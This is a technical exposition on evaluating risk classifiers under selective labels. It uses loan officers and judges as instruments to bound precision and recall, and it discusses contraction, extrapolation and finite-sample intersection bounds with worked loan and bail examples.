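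A lender that cares only about people who would accept a loan can learn their default rate by offering loans to everyone in a random group. If 20 of 200 flagged applicants decline and 72 of the other 180 default, precision among those who would accept is 0.40, apart from sampling error. Precision among all flagged applicants is between 0.36 (72/200) and 0.46 (92/200).

The officer may influence the applicant's choice as long as the loan terms stay the same. If an officer persuades hesitant applicants to take the loan, only D changes, as it should with an instrument, but offering them a lower interest rate may also change whether they default. Bail can cause both complications, because a defendant may have to pay the amount the judge set before going free, and that amount may affect the defendant's behavior.

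### Judges, hospital shifts and banking rules

Chyn and colleagues count at least 136 studies that use decision makers' tendencies as instruments. Judges are attractive instruments because many courts assign cases by rotation or lottery and judges disagree a lot. Their weak point is the exclusion restriction, since a judge rarely decides only on release. For the same reason, a loan officer who can only approve or refuse a standard product is a better instrument than one who negotiates terms.

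Exclusion is easier to defend when the instrument is the shift or day on which a patient arrives at hospital. If Y* is whether the patient was having a heart attack on arrival, the staff on duty cannot change it, although they might differ in how well they carry out or interpret the test. Comparability is more doubtful, because patients who arrive at three in the morning may be sicker than those who arrive on a weekday afternoon. It is therefore better to compare Tuesdays when different teams were on duty than to compare Tuesdays with Saturdays.

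The timing of banking regulations across US states seems the hardest of these instruments to justify for bounds. The state and the date together determine which rules applied, so if X includes both, the instrument does not vary among comparable applicants. If X leaves one out, the analyst has to assume that applicants with otherwise identical records were equally likely to default in different states or in different years. Differences in local unemployment could easily make that false, and a new rule may change the loans or who applies for them. The bounds also require default rates in two states to be equal, so it is not enough for the rates to move in parallel.

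### When the instrument is slightly invalid

Few real instruments are perfect, but an analyst can allow for a small violation and see how much the bounds widen. Suppose each officer's applicants with covariates x have a default rate within ε of the overall rate for such applicants. An officer's limits then apply to the overall rate once the analyst moves each of them outwards by ε:

L(x) − ε ≤ P(Y*=1 | x) ≤ U(x) + ε.

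The worst-case limits, which ignore the officer, are correct even if the instrument is useless. The analyst should therefore use them wherever they are tighter. In the loan example, this gives:

| Allowed difference from the overall default rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 to 0.500 | 0.556 to 0.847 |
| 1 percentage point | 0.290 to 0.510 | 0.532 to 0.872 |
| 2 percentage points | 0.280 to 0.520 | 0.509 to 0.874 |
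| 5 percentage points | 0.250 to 0.525 | 0.455 to 0.875 |
| 13 percentage points | 0.170 to 0.525 | 0.362 to 0.875 |

With an allowance of 13 points, the instrument no longer helps, and most of its benefit for the upper limits disappears at much smaller allowances. With an allowance of one point, the upper limit on recall is nearly back to its worst-case value, because few unflagged applicants default and one point is large relative to their default rate. An analyst might allow a smaller difference for low-risk groups.

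Another check is to calculate how large a violation would overturn each conclusion. The officers' records showed that the precision measured on approved loans, 0.264, was too low. That conclusion holds as long as the rate among each officer's flagged applicants is within about 3.6 percentage points of the overall rate. The conclusion that flagged applicants are riskier than unflagged ones holds for any violation below 10 percentage points.

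If an instrument fails the test, the same calculation gives the smallest violation that could explain the failure. Officers C and D had limits of 0.60 and 0.50, which are compatible only if ε is at least 0.05.

Analysts must choose ε by judgement. Differences in recorded risk between officers' caseloads give some idea of how uneven the assignment was, though unrecorded differences could be larger. The choice also depends on the number of officers, because L(x) and U(x) come from the most extreme records, and a single officer with unusual applicants can make either one wrong. Suppose officers' default rates followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, the figure Frandsen and colleagues used for judges' influence on convictions. Among 256 officers, the most extreme would probably be about 7 points from the average. Before relying on a limit, an analyst should therefore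 check how much it changes without the officer who supplies it.

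## Going from bounds to a single estimate

A bank may find a precision between 0.30 and 0.50 too vague to act on. Several methods use the same differences between decision makers to produce a single estimate. Every value in the range is compatible with comparable caseloads, so each method has to make a further assumption. If the estimate falls outside the range, then, sampling error aside, either the instrument is invalid or the further assumption is false, but an estimate inside the range could still be wrong.

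### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, which starts from the cases of the most lenient decision maker. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90% of defendants, and an analyst wants to know what would happen if a model released only 80%. The analyst ranks the defendants this judge released by the model's risk score and removes the riskiest until 80% of the judge's whole caseload is left. The remaining defendants' outcomes are known because the judge released them all. The analyst counts those who missed a hearing or reoffended, divides by the size of the whole caseload, and compares this failure rate with that of a judge who releases 80%.

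In the loan example, officer A approved 420 of 500 applicants, of whom 78 defaulted. Officer B approved 348 of 500, of whom 20 defaulted. Contracting A's loans to B's approval rate removes 72 of them, all from the 150 that went to flagged applicants. The flag alone doesn't rank those applicants, so suppose the analyst removes 72 at random. About 31 of the 78 flagged applicants who remain would default, along with the 18 unflagged defaulters, which gives a failure rate of 49/500, or 9.8%. B's failure rate was much lower, at 20/500, or 4.0%.

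The 9.8% is the failure rate when A decides first and the model then refuses some of the people A approved. If the model worked alone at the same approval rate, it would approve all 300 unflagged applicants and 48 flagged ones. A refused 30 of those unflagged applicants, and nobody knows whether they would have defaulted. Given the bounds on the two groups' default rates, the model's own failure rate is between 6.5% and 14.4%. To use 9.8% as the model's own rate, the analyst has to assume that the model would refuse everyone the most lenient officer refused, or at least that any differences cancel out. That is a reasonable approximation if the lenient officer refuses only a few people and the model also ranks them as the riskiest. In this example, the assumption hardly affects the comparison with B, since even 6.5% is worse than B's 4.0%.

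Contraction cannot evaluate a model at an approval rate higher than the most lenient decision maker's. It is also imprecise if that person handled few cases, though an analyst can pool cases from several lenient decision makers.

A failure rate is not recall. For a rule that refuses everyone it flags,

failure rate = P(Y\*=1) × (1 − recall).

Converting a failure rate into recall requires the overall default rate, which in the loan example could be anywhere from 15.6% to 29.6%. If the bank refused every flagged applicant as well as everyone A refused, the failure rate would be 18/500, or 3.6%, but the combined rule's recall could be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.88. The overall default rate is the same whichever rule the bank uses, though, so a rule with a lower failure rate always has higher recall. The bank can therefore use contraction to find which of two rules catches more defaulters, but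 not what share of defaulters either rule catches.

Contraction's developers tested it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice, and reported that it was useful for comparing human decisions with machine predictions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used it to study bail. In one policy simulation, a model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time. But a model that jails 41.9% fewer people must release many whom judges detained, and contraction can show what those people would do only if a more lenient judge released others like them. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore combined several strategies, including the near-random assignment of judges.

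*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* calls contraction a heuristic and mentions that Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi extended it to immigration detention. It also describes a different approach to people whom nobody selects, in which De-Arteaga and co-authors fill in a bad outcome for cases that decision makers would consistently reject. They assume that experts who all agree are right. This may be sensible for the most obvious cases, but it means the model can't be used to detect a mistake that the experts share.

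### Extrapolating to full release

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If the court assigned cases at random, the misconduct rate among this judge's released defendants would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so they extrapolate from real judges. They plot the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against that judge's release rate, fit a line or curve, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%.

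They wanted to know how much of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City would remain if they compared only defendants with the same misconduct potential. Misconduct meant missing a court appearance or being arrested for a new crime before the case ended. Their data cover 595,186 cases from November 2008 to November 2013 and 268 judges, who released 73% of defendants overall.

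For each race, they needed the average risk among all defendants. With that number, written μ, they could work out how often a judge released defendants who would go on to offend:

P(released | would offend) = P(released and offended) / μ.

The numerator is on record. One minus this fraction is the share of would-be offenders whom the judge detains, which is the judge's own recall. A similar formula covers defendants who would not offend.

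They estimated μ with a straight line, a quadratic curve and a local linear regression, which fits a line mainly to the judges with the highest release rates.

| Curve | Estimated risk, white defendants | Estimated risk, Black defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 6.2 points |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 7.5 points |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% | 9.0 points |

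After adjustment for the time and place of the hearing, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Using the local linear estimates, Arnold and colleagues attribute 4.2 of those points, or 62%, to judges treating defendants with the same misconduct potential differently. The rest reflects the difference in average risk. The 62% figure was their most conservative estimate, since a larger difference in risk explains more of the gap. They also estimate that 87% of judges treated equally risky white and Black defendants differently.

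The same approach can estimate precision and recall. The analyst extrapolates two quantities to full release, the share of released defendants who offend and the share who are both flagged and offend. Recall is the second quantity divided by the first, and precision is the second divided by the share of all defendants who are flagged.

### What the curve has to get right

The extra assumption is that the fitted curve stays accurate between the most lenient judges and full release. Arnold and colleagues do not need monotonicity, and a footnote gives a simple model in which it fails. Each judge lines defendants up in order of how willing the judge is to release them, and releases the first share κ. Let λ measure the judge's skill, meaning how steeply the true risk rises along that line. The misconduct rate among the people the judge releases is then

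μ + ½ × λ × (κ − 1).

A skilled judge has a lower misconduct rate than an unskilled one with the same release rate. As κ approaches 1, the last term vanishes, so every judge's misconduct rate approaches μ regardless of skill. If lenient and strict judges are equally skilled on average, the judges will scatter around a straight line that reaches μ at full release. If average skill changes at a constant rate with leniency, the correct curve is quadratic.

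Extrapolating along a straight line can give an estimate far outside the bounds, as it does in the loan example. Among flagged applicants, A approved 75%, with a default rate of 0.40 on those loans, and B approved 54%, with a default rate of 0.074. A line through these two points gives a default rate of 0.79 at full approval, but the bounds are 0.30 to 0.50.

Most of the difference between 0.074 and 0.40 comes from B being better at picking whom to approve, but the line is drawn as if all of it came from A approving more people. For example, if the true default rate is 0.42, 48% of the people A refused would have defaulted, not much more than the 40% among those A approved. For B, the figures are 83% of those refused and 7% of those approved. With B's skill, A would have had a much lower default rate at the same approval rate, and the line would have been flatter.

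### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Real decision makers do differ in this way, as the earlier example of radiologists showed. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) studied how radiologists diagnose pneumonia. The labels are selective because only patients whom the radiologist did not diagnose can later turn out to be missed cases.

*Selection with Skills*, Chan's early summary of the research, reports that radiologists with higher diagnosis rates also had higher rates of pneumonia among the patients they did not diagnose. If all radiologists were equally skilled, those who diagnosed more patients would leave fewer sick people among the rest. To estimate how common pneumonia was, an analyst would extrapolate to a radiologist who diagnoses nobody. Because the two rates rise together, this would put the rate among all patients below the rate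 among those an average radiologist left undiagnosed, which makes sense only if radiologists are worse than chance.

Random differences in skill would only scatter the points around the line. The correlation between skill and leniency is a more serious problem. Chan and colleagues estimate that radiologists consider a missed pneumonia worse than a false alarm, so those who are less sure of their readings diagnose it in more patients. Similarly, a bank officer who can't tell good applicants from bad ones might refuse anyone who looks doubtful. Chan and colleagues warn that ignoring differences in skill can give "highly misleading results" in research that uses the assignment of decision makers as an instrument.

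### Many judges, near-complete release and flexible curves

Two officers, one approving 54% of flagged applicants and the other 75%, are a poor test of extrapolation. The method works better when there are many decision makers, some of whom approve nearly everyone, and when the fitted curve can bend. To see why, suppose that 40% of applicants would default and that more lenient officers are less skilled, with λ falling by 0.1 for every 10-percentage-point increase in approval rate.

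| Share of applicants approved | Default rate on approved loans |
|---|---|
| 60% | 28.0% |
| 80% | 36.0% |
| 90% | 38.5% |

A straight line through the first two rows reaches 44% at full approval. A line through the last two reaches 41%, which is closer to the true 40% because the line extrapolates less far and uses officers with more similar skills. A quadratic through all three gives exactly 40%, but only because skill changes at a constant rate in this example. The most lenient officers' records also limit the default rate to between about 35% and 45%, so if a badly chosen curve gave an estimate that was far wrong, the estimate would fall outside that range.

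Arnold and colleagues have 268 judges, and the curves they fit look similar over most of the range of release rates. They note that highly lenient judges could also provide conservative bounds without extrapolation. For example, if a judge released 90% of defendants and 35% of those released offended, the average risk would be between 31.5% and 41.5%. The estimate would then depend much less on the extrapolation assumption than it does for the flagged loan applicants.

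They also tested the method on an average they could check. They used recorded characteristics to predict the misconduct of every defendant, released or detained, and then extrapolated the average prediction from released defendants to everyone. The 95% confidence interval of the local linear estimate included the true average prediction for Black defendants and narrowly missed the one for white defendants. This is good evidence that the curves can extrapolate the risk captured by recorded characteristics, but weaker evidence that they can do so for what a judge noticed in the courtroom, which the predictions leave out.

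Some of the judges in the plot are also less lenient than they look. The court assigned judges almost at random only within the same courtroom and period, so the release rates are adjusted for both. A judge whose adjusted rate is above 90% may have released a smaller share of defendants while working in courtrooms or periods with riskier defendants. The adjustment assumes that each courtroom and period shifts all judges' rates by the same amount. Arnold and colleagues relaxed this assumption in further checks, and their main finding still held.

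The choice of curve still moves the estimated risk of Black defendants from 39.4% to 43.6%, a much larger change than the straight-line estimate's standard error of 0.6 percentage points. An analyst who reported only the straight-line estimate would overstate how precisely the risk is known.

There may also be people whom no judge would release, and De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this is common under selective labels. Suppose every judge detains the same 5% of defendants, nearly all of whom would offend if released. The true curve would then turn sharply upwards above a release rate of 95%. A curve fitted to the existing judges could not show this, however many judges there were, but the bounds would still be correct.

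### Building a model from extrapolated averages

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, use the same idea to train a model as well as to judge decisions. The coefficients of a linear regression depend only on certain averages, such as the average product of each input and the outcome. The analyst can extrapolate each of those averages to full release and then fit the regression for all defendants, without guessing what any detained person would have done.

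They applied this to New York bail data, with twelve inputs covering criminal history and current charges. Some judges in these data released 85% or more of their defendants on average. The corrected model had about 12.5% less squared error than a conventional model trained only on released defendants. But correcting for selection barely changed the racial gap in risk scores. The conventional model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

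To remove that gap, they regressed each input on race and misconduct potential and subtracted the part associated with race. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, so an unadjusted model that gave weight to convictions would raise their scores. The adjusted model closed the gap and still had 12.1% less squared error than the conventional one.

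The gain in accuracy deserves some caution because the error depends on the hidden outcomes and so has to be estimated from the same extrapolated averages. The corrected regression chooses its coefficients to minimise this estimate, so it could hardly have come out worse than a conventional regression on the same inputs. How much better it really is depends on whether the curves are right. Arnold and colleagues write that, without a maximally lenient judge, the method identifies the averages only if the chosen functional form is "locally accurate".

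### When several decision makers identify the rate exactly

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao) examines when the records determine the default rate exactly, without the analyst having to choose a curve. A valid instrument alone is not enough. According to the paper, earlier work on selective labels had not shown this.

Let U stand for everything relevant that officers could see and the data lack. The paper assumes that D and Y\* are independent given X and U, and that every applicant has some chance of approval given X and U. The instrument must satisfy the usual conditions, including that officers differ in their approval rates. The extra condition is called "no unmeasured common effect modifiers":

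Cov( Cov(D, Z | X, U), P(Y\*=1 | X, U) | X=x ) = 0.

With two officers, this means that the difference between their chances of approving an applicant must be unrelated to that applicant's risk, among applicants with the same recorded data. If it holds, the default rate is

P(Y\*=1 | X=x) = Cov(D × Y, Z | X=x) / Cov(D, Z | X=x).

The paper proves that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient for this formula. With two officers, the formula simplifies to the difference in recorded defaults per applicant divided by the difference in approval rates. This ratio is the number of extra defaults per extra loan the lenient officer makes. If the extra loans are spread evenly across risky and safe applicants, their default rate will equal the rate for all applicants.

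For example, suppose that half of all applicants have a 10% chance of default and half have a 50% chance, and that only the officers can tell the groups apart. The overall default rate is 30%. A strict officer approves 70% of the safer group and 30% of the riskier one, or 50% of applicants overall, and defaults on approved loans amount to 11% of all applicants. A lenient officer approves 90% and 50%, or 70% overall, and defaults amount to 17% of all applicants. The formula gives (0.17 − 0.11) / (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.30, which is the true rate. A straight-line extrapolation of the default rates on approved loans gives 0.28.

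Suppose instead that the lenient officer approves 10 percentage points more of the safer group and 30 points more of the riskier one. The overall approval rate stays the same, but the formula gives 0.40. The officers' records are consistent with any rate from 0.19 to 0.49, so we couldn't detect the error from them.

The paper gives three situations that satisfy the condition. First, the recorded data might contain everything that predicts default. Second, the unrecorded factors that influence officers might be independent of those that influence default. Third, all officers might respond to unrecorded information in the same additive way, each adding a personal level of leniency that depends only on the recorded data, as in the example with 20 extra points for both groups. The paper describes these restrictions as often implausible. The additive case is unlikely to hold when officers differ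 in skill, because a skilled officer reacts more strongly to unrecorded signs of risk.

Here is what straight-line extrapolation and the exact formula give for the loan example, including the two groups of flagged applicants:

| Applicants | Bounds on default rate | Straight line | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.24 |
| All unflagged | 0.06 to 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
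| Flagged, missed payments | 0.54 to 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Flagged, no credit history | 0.07 to 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The exact formula gives a default rate of 124% for all flagged applicants, because A made 42 more loans than B to these applicants and had 52 more defaults. The extra condition clearly fails, since A was much more willing than B to approve people who would default.

The straight line does better within the two groups. Averaging 0.63 and 0.07 gives a precision of 0.35, which is well inside the bounds, whereas the pooled line gave 0.79. Much of B's apparent skill was a reluctance to lend to people with missed payments, which the analyst can see in the data. Recording more covariates can therefore help a good deal with extrapolation. But averaging can also hide bad estimates. The exact formula's average of 0.44 looks reasonable, although the estimates for both groups are outside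 their bounds.

With more than two officers, the analyst has to number them to calculate the covariances, and changing the numbering can change the answer. The analyst can check the condition by applying the formula to each pair of officers. If the resulting default rates vary widely between pairs, the condition cannot hold for all of them.

Liu and colleagues are more cautious and give a single estimate of the accuracy-fairness frontier only under unconfoundedness and strict overlap.

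### A test on home loans

Chen, Li and Mao tested both the exact formula and the bounds on 10,459 approved home-loan applications. They knew every outcome, so they could hide some and check the results. They simulated ten officers, assigned one at random to each application, and let the officers act on a variable that the classifiers could not use, the part of the outcome that the recorded data failed to predict. In one version, the officers used this variable in the additive way that makes the exact formula valid. In the other, they combined it with the recorded risk in a way that did not guarantee the formula would be valid.

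The method based on bounds minimizes the largest possible gap between a classifier's error and that of the best classifier, which does not require a single default rate. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means predicting default when the midpoint of the bounds is above one half, and giving less weight to applicants whose bounds leave the answer in doubt.

They repeated the experiment 50 times for each of three strengths of the hidden variable. Reweighting the approved loans by recorded characteristics did about as well as training on them without any correction. The two methods that used the officers' identities gained more as the hidden variable became stronger, and the method based on bounds gained most. It was more accurate than the exact formula even in the version of the experiment where the formula was valid.

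According to the paper, the likely reason is that the exact formula requires a ratio that is hard to estimate. If two officers' approval rates differ by only one percentage point, an error of half a point in the difference between their recorded defaults moves the estimated default rate by 50 points. The bounds don't require such a ratio. The experiment shows that a model trained on a range can outperform one trained on a single number. It does not show that the midpoint of the bounds is a good estimate of precision or recall, because it measured only how well the trained classifiers predicted defaults.

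## Estimating the bounds from a finite sample

Most of the ranges so far were calculated as if the counts in the loan example described a whole population. A real bank has only a sample, so it has to estimate both ends of each range. Its applicants also differ in dozens of recorded ways, rather than in the single flag used in the example. Rambachan and colleagues show how to estimate the bounds with machine-learning models. Their method is easiest to follow for one instrument value, which here means using only one officer's records. Comparing many officers adds a problem, because some officers' estimated limits will, by chance, be tighter than their true limits.

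### Three parts of the data

Based on officer A's records, the default rate among applicants with covariates x lies between L_A(x), the share of A's applicants known to have defaulted, and U_A(x), which is L_A(x) plus the share A refused. To estimate these limits and the resulting range for recall, the analyst splits the applications at random into three equal parts.

The analyst uses the first part to fit models that predict from X whether an application goes to A, whether one of A's applicants becomes a known defaulter, and whether A refuses an applicant. The analyst also estimates the approval rate p(x) and the default rate m(x) on approved loans for all officers together.

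With the second part, the analyst estimates the limits themselves. Each applicant gets a value with a doubly robust correction:

L̂_A(X) + 1(Z=A)/q(X) × (Y − L̂_A(X)).

Here L̂_A(X) is the first model's prediction, q(X) is the chance that the application goes to A, and 1(Z=A) is 1 for A's applicants and 0 for all others. The correction works as it did for missing outcomes, except that the weight depends on which officer gets the application rather than on whether the officer approves it. The analyst regresses these values on X to get a lower limit for each kind of applicant, and does the same for the upper limit.

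With a genuine lottery, the bank knows q(X) exactly, so mistakes in the other models don't bias the average.

The analyst uses the third part to find the highest and lowest recall that the estimated limits allow. Separate parts are needed because a flexible model partly memorises the cases it was fitted to. Its errors on those cases look too small, so a correction calculated from them would be too small as well. Splitting leaves only a third of the data for the last step, but the analyst can rotate the three roles and average the results.

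### Turning recall into a linear program

Rambachan and colleagues write the default rate among all applicants with covariates x as m(x) + P(D=0 | x) × δ(x), where δ(x) is the confounding function, the gap in default rates between refused and approved applicants. Officer A's records limit that gap:

(L_A(x) − m(x)) / P(D=0 | x) ≤ δ(x) ≤ (U_A(x) − m(x)) / P(D=0 | x).

The appendix of the paper's May 2024 version defines these limits correctly, but the printed estimation steps for recall use L_A(x) and U_A(x) themselves as the limits on δ(x), without subtracting m(x) or dividing by P(D=0 | x). Implementing those steps as printed would put the default rate among flagged applicants between 0.37 and 0.46, although any rate from 0.30 to 0.55 is consistent with A's records.

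The remaining task is to choose δ(x) within its limits so as to make recall as high or as low as possible. Charnes and Cooper's substitution, mentioned earlier, turns this into a linear program. For officer A, let u be the position of the flagged applicants' default rate between its limits, from 0 at the lower limit to 1 at the upper one, and let v be the same for unflagged applicants. Then

recall = (0.12 + 0.10u) / (0.156 + 0.10u + 0.06v).

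Let k be one divided by the bottom of this fraction, and let u′ = k × u and v′ = k × v. The problem becomes

- maximise 0.12k + 0.10u′
- subject to 0.156k + 0.10u′ + 0.06v′ = 1, with u′ and v′ between 0 and k.

The problem is now linear, and its solution is k = 3.906, u′ = 3.906 and v′ = 0, which gives a recall of 0.859. Dividing u′ and v′ by k recovers u = 1 and v = 0, so the flagged applicants are at their upper limit and the unflagged ones at their lower limit, as before.

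With real data, each case in the third part has its own u, so 10,000 cases give a program with 10,001 variables, which a computer can solve quickly. The analyst estimates the lower and upper limits with separate regressions, so the estimated lower limit can exceed the upper one for some applicants. The program then has no solution until the analyst trims the limits.

### Confidence intervals for precision, but only a rate for recall

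The bounds on precision are averages over flagged cases. Rambachan and colleagues prove that estimates of such bounds approximately follow a normal distribution in large samples and show how to estimate its spread, so an analyst can put standard errors on both limits. Their result requires the errors of the first-stage models to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases. Many machine-learning methods can achieve this. With 10,000 cases, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, and the product of two errors of that size is 0.01, the same order as ordinary sampling error.

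For recall and other kinds of positive-class performance, the paper proves only how fast the estimated bounds approach the true ones. Their error is at most of the order of

1/√n + (products of first-stage errors) + (typical error in the estimated limits).

The last term is not multiplied by another error, so it can be much larger than the others. A convergence rate also leaves out the constants, so a bank cannot use it to judge whether its estimate is likely to be off by one percentage point or by ten.

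The difficulty is that, in general, the solution changes abruptly when a case crosses the cut-off between the upper and lower limits. But this cannot happen when b(X) is a yes-or-no flag, because the cut-off then always separates flagged cases from unflagged ones. For a fixed officer, the program is therefore unnecessary. The earlier formulas for the highest and lowest recall, with L_A(X) and U_A(X) as the limits, already give each bound as a ratio of two averages. Neither m(x) nor P(D=0 | x) appears, so the analyst doesn't have to divide by a refusal rate that may be close to zero. Both averages are of the kind for which the paper proves a normal approximation, and standard errors for a ratio of averages are textbook material. If a and b are each case's contributions to the top and bottom, and R is the estimated ratio, the standard error is

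(standard deviation of a − R × b) / (average of b × √n).

The same conditions on the first-stage models apply, and the average in the denominator must not be close to zero. The shortcut does not extend directly to the generalized true positive rate, for which the analyst has to estimate the cut-off.

In the loan example, officer A had 500 applicants. Recall is highest when we count 128 of them as defaulters, of whom the model flagged 110. That gives an estimate of 0.859 with a standard error of 0.031. The lowest recall is 60/108, or 0.556, with a standard error of 0.048. Most of the uncertainty in the upper limit comes from having only 18 unflagged applicants who got a loan from A and defaulted.

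### An interval for the true value or for the whole range

A confidence interval can be designed to cover either the whole identified set or just the true value in 95% of samples. Covering just the true value is easier because, if the identified set is wide, the true recall can't be near both ends, so an error at only one of them could exclude it.

To cover the true value, the analyst can therefore extend a wide range by 1.645 standard errors at each end, the multiple for a one-sided 95% interval. Extending it by 1.96 at each end covers the whole set at least 95% of the time. For officer A's records, this gives:

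| Measure | Estimated range | 95% interval for the true value | 95% interval for the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.300 to 0.550 | 0.247 to 0.608 | 0.236 to 0.619 |
| Recall | 0.556 to 0.859 | 0.477 to 0.910 | 0.462 to 0.920 |

The smaller multiple would be wrong for a very narrow range, because an error at either end could then exclude the true value. Imbens and Manski dealt with this in 2004 by letting the multiple c depend on the estimated width. It solves

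Φ(c + width / standard error) − Φ(−c) = 0.95,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the standard error is the larger of the two. The multiple is 1.645 for a wide range, about 1.68 when the range is as wide as one standard error, and 1.96 when the limits coincide.

The 95% in this formula applies to the true value. For a wide range, the interval may contain the whole set only 90% of the time, since each end has a 5% chance of falling short. *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) gives the same formula but describes the interval as containing the whole set at least 95% of the time.

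According to *On the power properties of inference for parameters with interval identified sets* (2024), the Imbens-Manski interval is valid in large samples when the estimated lower limit cannot exceed the estimated upper one. Raw counts from a single officer meet this condition because the distance between the limits is the share of applicants the officer refused. In 2009, Stoye proposed two alternatives, one that accounts for the correlation between the errors in the two limits and one that needs weaker conditions.

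When positive cases are rare, sampling error can greatly affect estimates of recall. The lenient officer in an earlier example recorded 7 defaults among flagged applicants and 3 among the others, which gave estimated bounds on recall of 0.28 and 0.85. The 95% interval for true recall is wider, roughly 0.13 to 0.98, and it relies on a normal approximation that is doubtful with only three unflagged defaulters.

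### Why many officers make the range too narrow

The highest of the officers' estimated lower limits and the lowest of their estimated upper limits tend to come from officers whose figures are extreme by chance. An officer who happened to get unusually many defaulters will have an estimated lower limit that is too high, which makes that officer more likely to supply the maximum.

Suppose 50 officers each receive 100 flagged applications, and every officer's true lower limit is 0.30. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.046. The largest of 50 such estimates is on average about 2.25 standard errors too high, so the estimated lower limit comes out at about 0.40 instead of 0.30. The average excess depends on the number of officers and on how many cases each one has:

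| Officers | 100 flagged cases each | 1,000 flagged cases each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| 50 | 0.103 | 0.033 |

The estimated upper limit has the opposite error and is too low on average. If every officer's true upper limit is 0.50, the smallest of 50 estimates averages about 0.39. The estimated lower limit then typically exceeds the estimated upper limit, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that the instrument is invalid.

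The size of the bias depends on how close the officers' true limits are. A's and B's lower limits for flagged applicants, 0.30 and 0.04, are so far apart that chance will almost never reverse their order. Their upper limits, 0.55 and 0.50, differ by only about one standard error of the difference. If those are the true values, the smaller of the two estimates averages 0.496 instead of 0.50, a negligible error.

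In *Intersection Bounds*, Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009) warn that the simple estimates can be severely biased and routinely understate the size of the identified set. More data of the same kind reduces the bias, but adding more officers with few cases each may increase it.

### Correcting each estimate before choosing the largest

Chernozhukov and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a multiple of each officer's standard error from that officer's estimate, then take the largest result as the lower limit. For the upper limit, the analyst adds the multiple and takes the smallest result. Officers with few cases have large standard errors, so they need a much higher estimate to set the lower limit.

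The multiple depends on the aim. For a corrected estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low, it is about 2.2 with 50 equally informative officers, which brings the estimated lower limit in the example back from 0.40 to about 0.30. For a lower limit that exceeds the true one in only 5% of samples, the multiple is about 3.1, and the limit averages about 0.26. The method can leave out officers whose estimates are so low that they are very unlikely to supply the maximum, which makes the multiple smaller.

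A simpler precaution is to combine officers into a few groups based on their approval rates from earlier years. If officers are a valid instrument, so are groups of them. Five groups of ten officers would have 1,000 flagged applicants each, and the largest of their five estimates would be only about 0.017 too high on average. However, grouping averages an unusually informative officer's data with data from less informative ones.

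Stoye's later paper, *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020), gives a confidence interval even when the estimated limits cross. It applies the method to experiments by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth. In one, which measured effort without a bonus, the estimated lower limit was 0.343 and the upper one 0.331, and the method gave an interval from 0.318 to 0.356. The method is useful when each limit has an ordinary normal error, but it does not correct the bias from choosing the most extreme of 50 officers. Readers who see only the interval may also miss that the limits crossed, which may mean that the instrument is invalid.

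### Smoothing the maximum, or picking one officer

Taking a maximum causes a second difficulty. The result has a kink wherever two officers' limits are equal, and the usual corrections for machine-learning estimates need a smooth function. Rambachan and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with a smooth approximation, following Levis and colleagues. For limits v₁ to v_p from p officers, it is

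(1/α) × log(exp(αv₁) + … + exp(αv_p)),

where the analyst chooses α. The larger α is, the closer the result is to the true maximum. A similar formula approximates the minimum.

This approximation is never below the maximum and can exceed it by up to log(p)/α. Smoothing therefore makes the lower limit too high and the upper limit too low, so the range is too narrow even in an infinite sample. In the loan example with α = 50, the smoothed upper limit for flagged applicants is 0.498 instead of 0.500, which hardly matters. But with 50 officers whose limits are all equal, the error is log(50)/α, or 0.08 for the same α.

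The analyst can keep the error from making the range too narrow by moving each limit outwards by log(p)/α. Increasing α also reduces the error, but it makes the function bend more sharply, so the normal approximation needs a larger sample. Rambachan and colleagues also mention the Boltzmann operator, a weighted average that gives most weight to the largest limits. An average can't exceed the largest value, so its error makes the range too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow.

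Instead of smoothing, an analyst can use one part of the data to pick the officer who seems to supply the limit for each kind of applicant, and another part to estimate that officer's limit. Chance errors in the first part then don't bias the estimate from the second. In the example of 50 equal officers, the estimate would average 0.30, but it would be noisier, with a standard error of about 0.065 if the analyst split the cases in half. If the analyst picks the wrong officer, the range is too wide but still correct on average.

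The estimate centres on the sharpest limit only if such mistakes are rare or unimportant. Levis and colleagues ensure this with a margin condition, under which the best limit is usually well separated from the next best. A's and B's lower limits for flagged applicants are well separated, but their upper limits are so close that an analyst with all 1,000 applications would still pick the wrong officer about 16% of the time. Near-ties are likely for many kinds of applicant when there are dozens of officers with similar habits. Rambachan and colleagues leave using margin conditions in their own setting to future work.

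### How the estimates performed in simulations

Rambachan and colleagues tested their estimator of the recall bounds on simulated data, for which they could calculate the true bounds. The simulations used outcome-ratio bounds rather than an instrument. These limited the probability of a positive outcome among unselected cases to between two-thirds and one and a half times the probability among selected cases with the same covariates.

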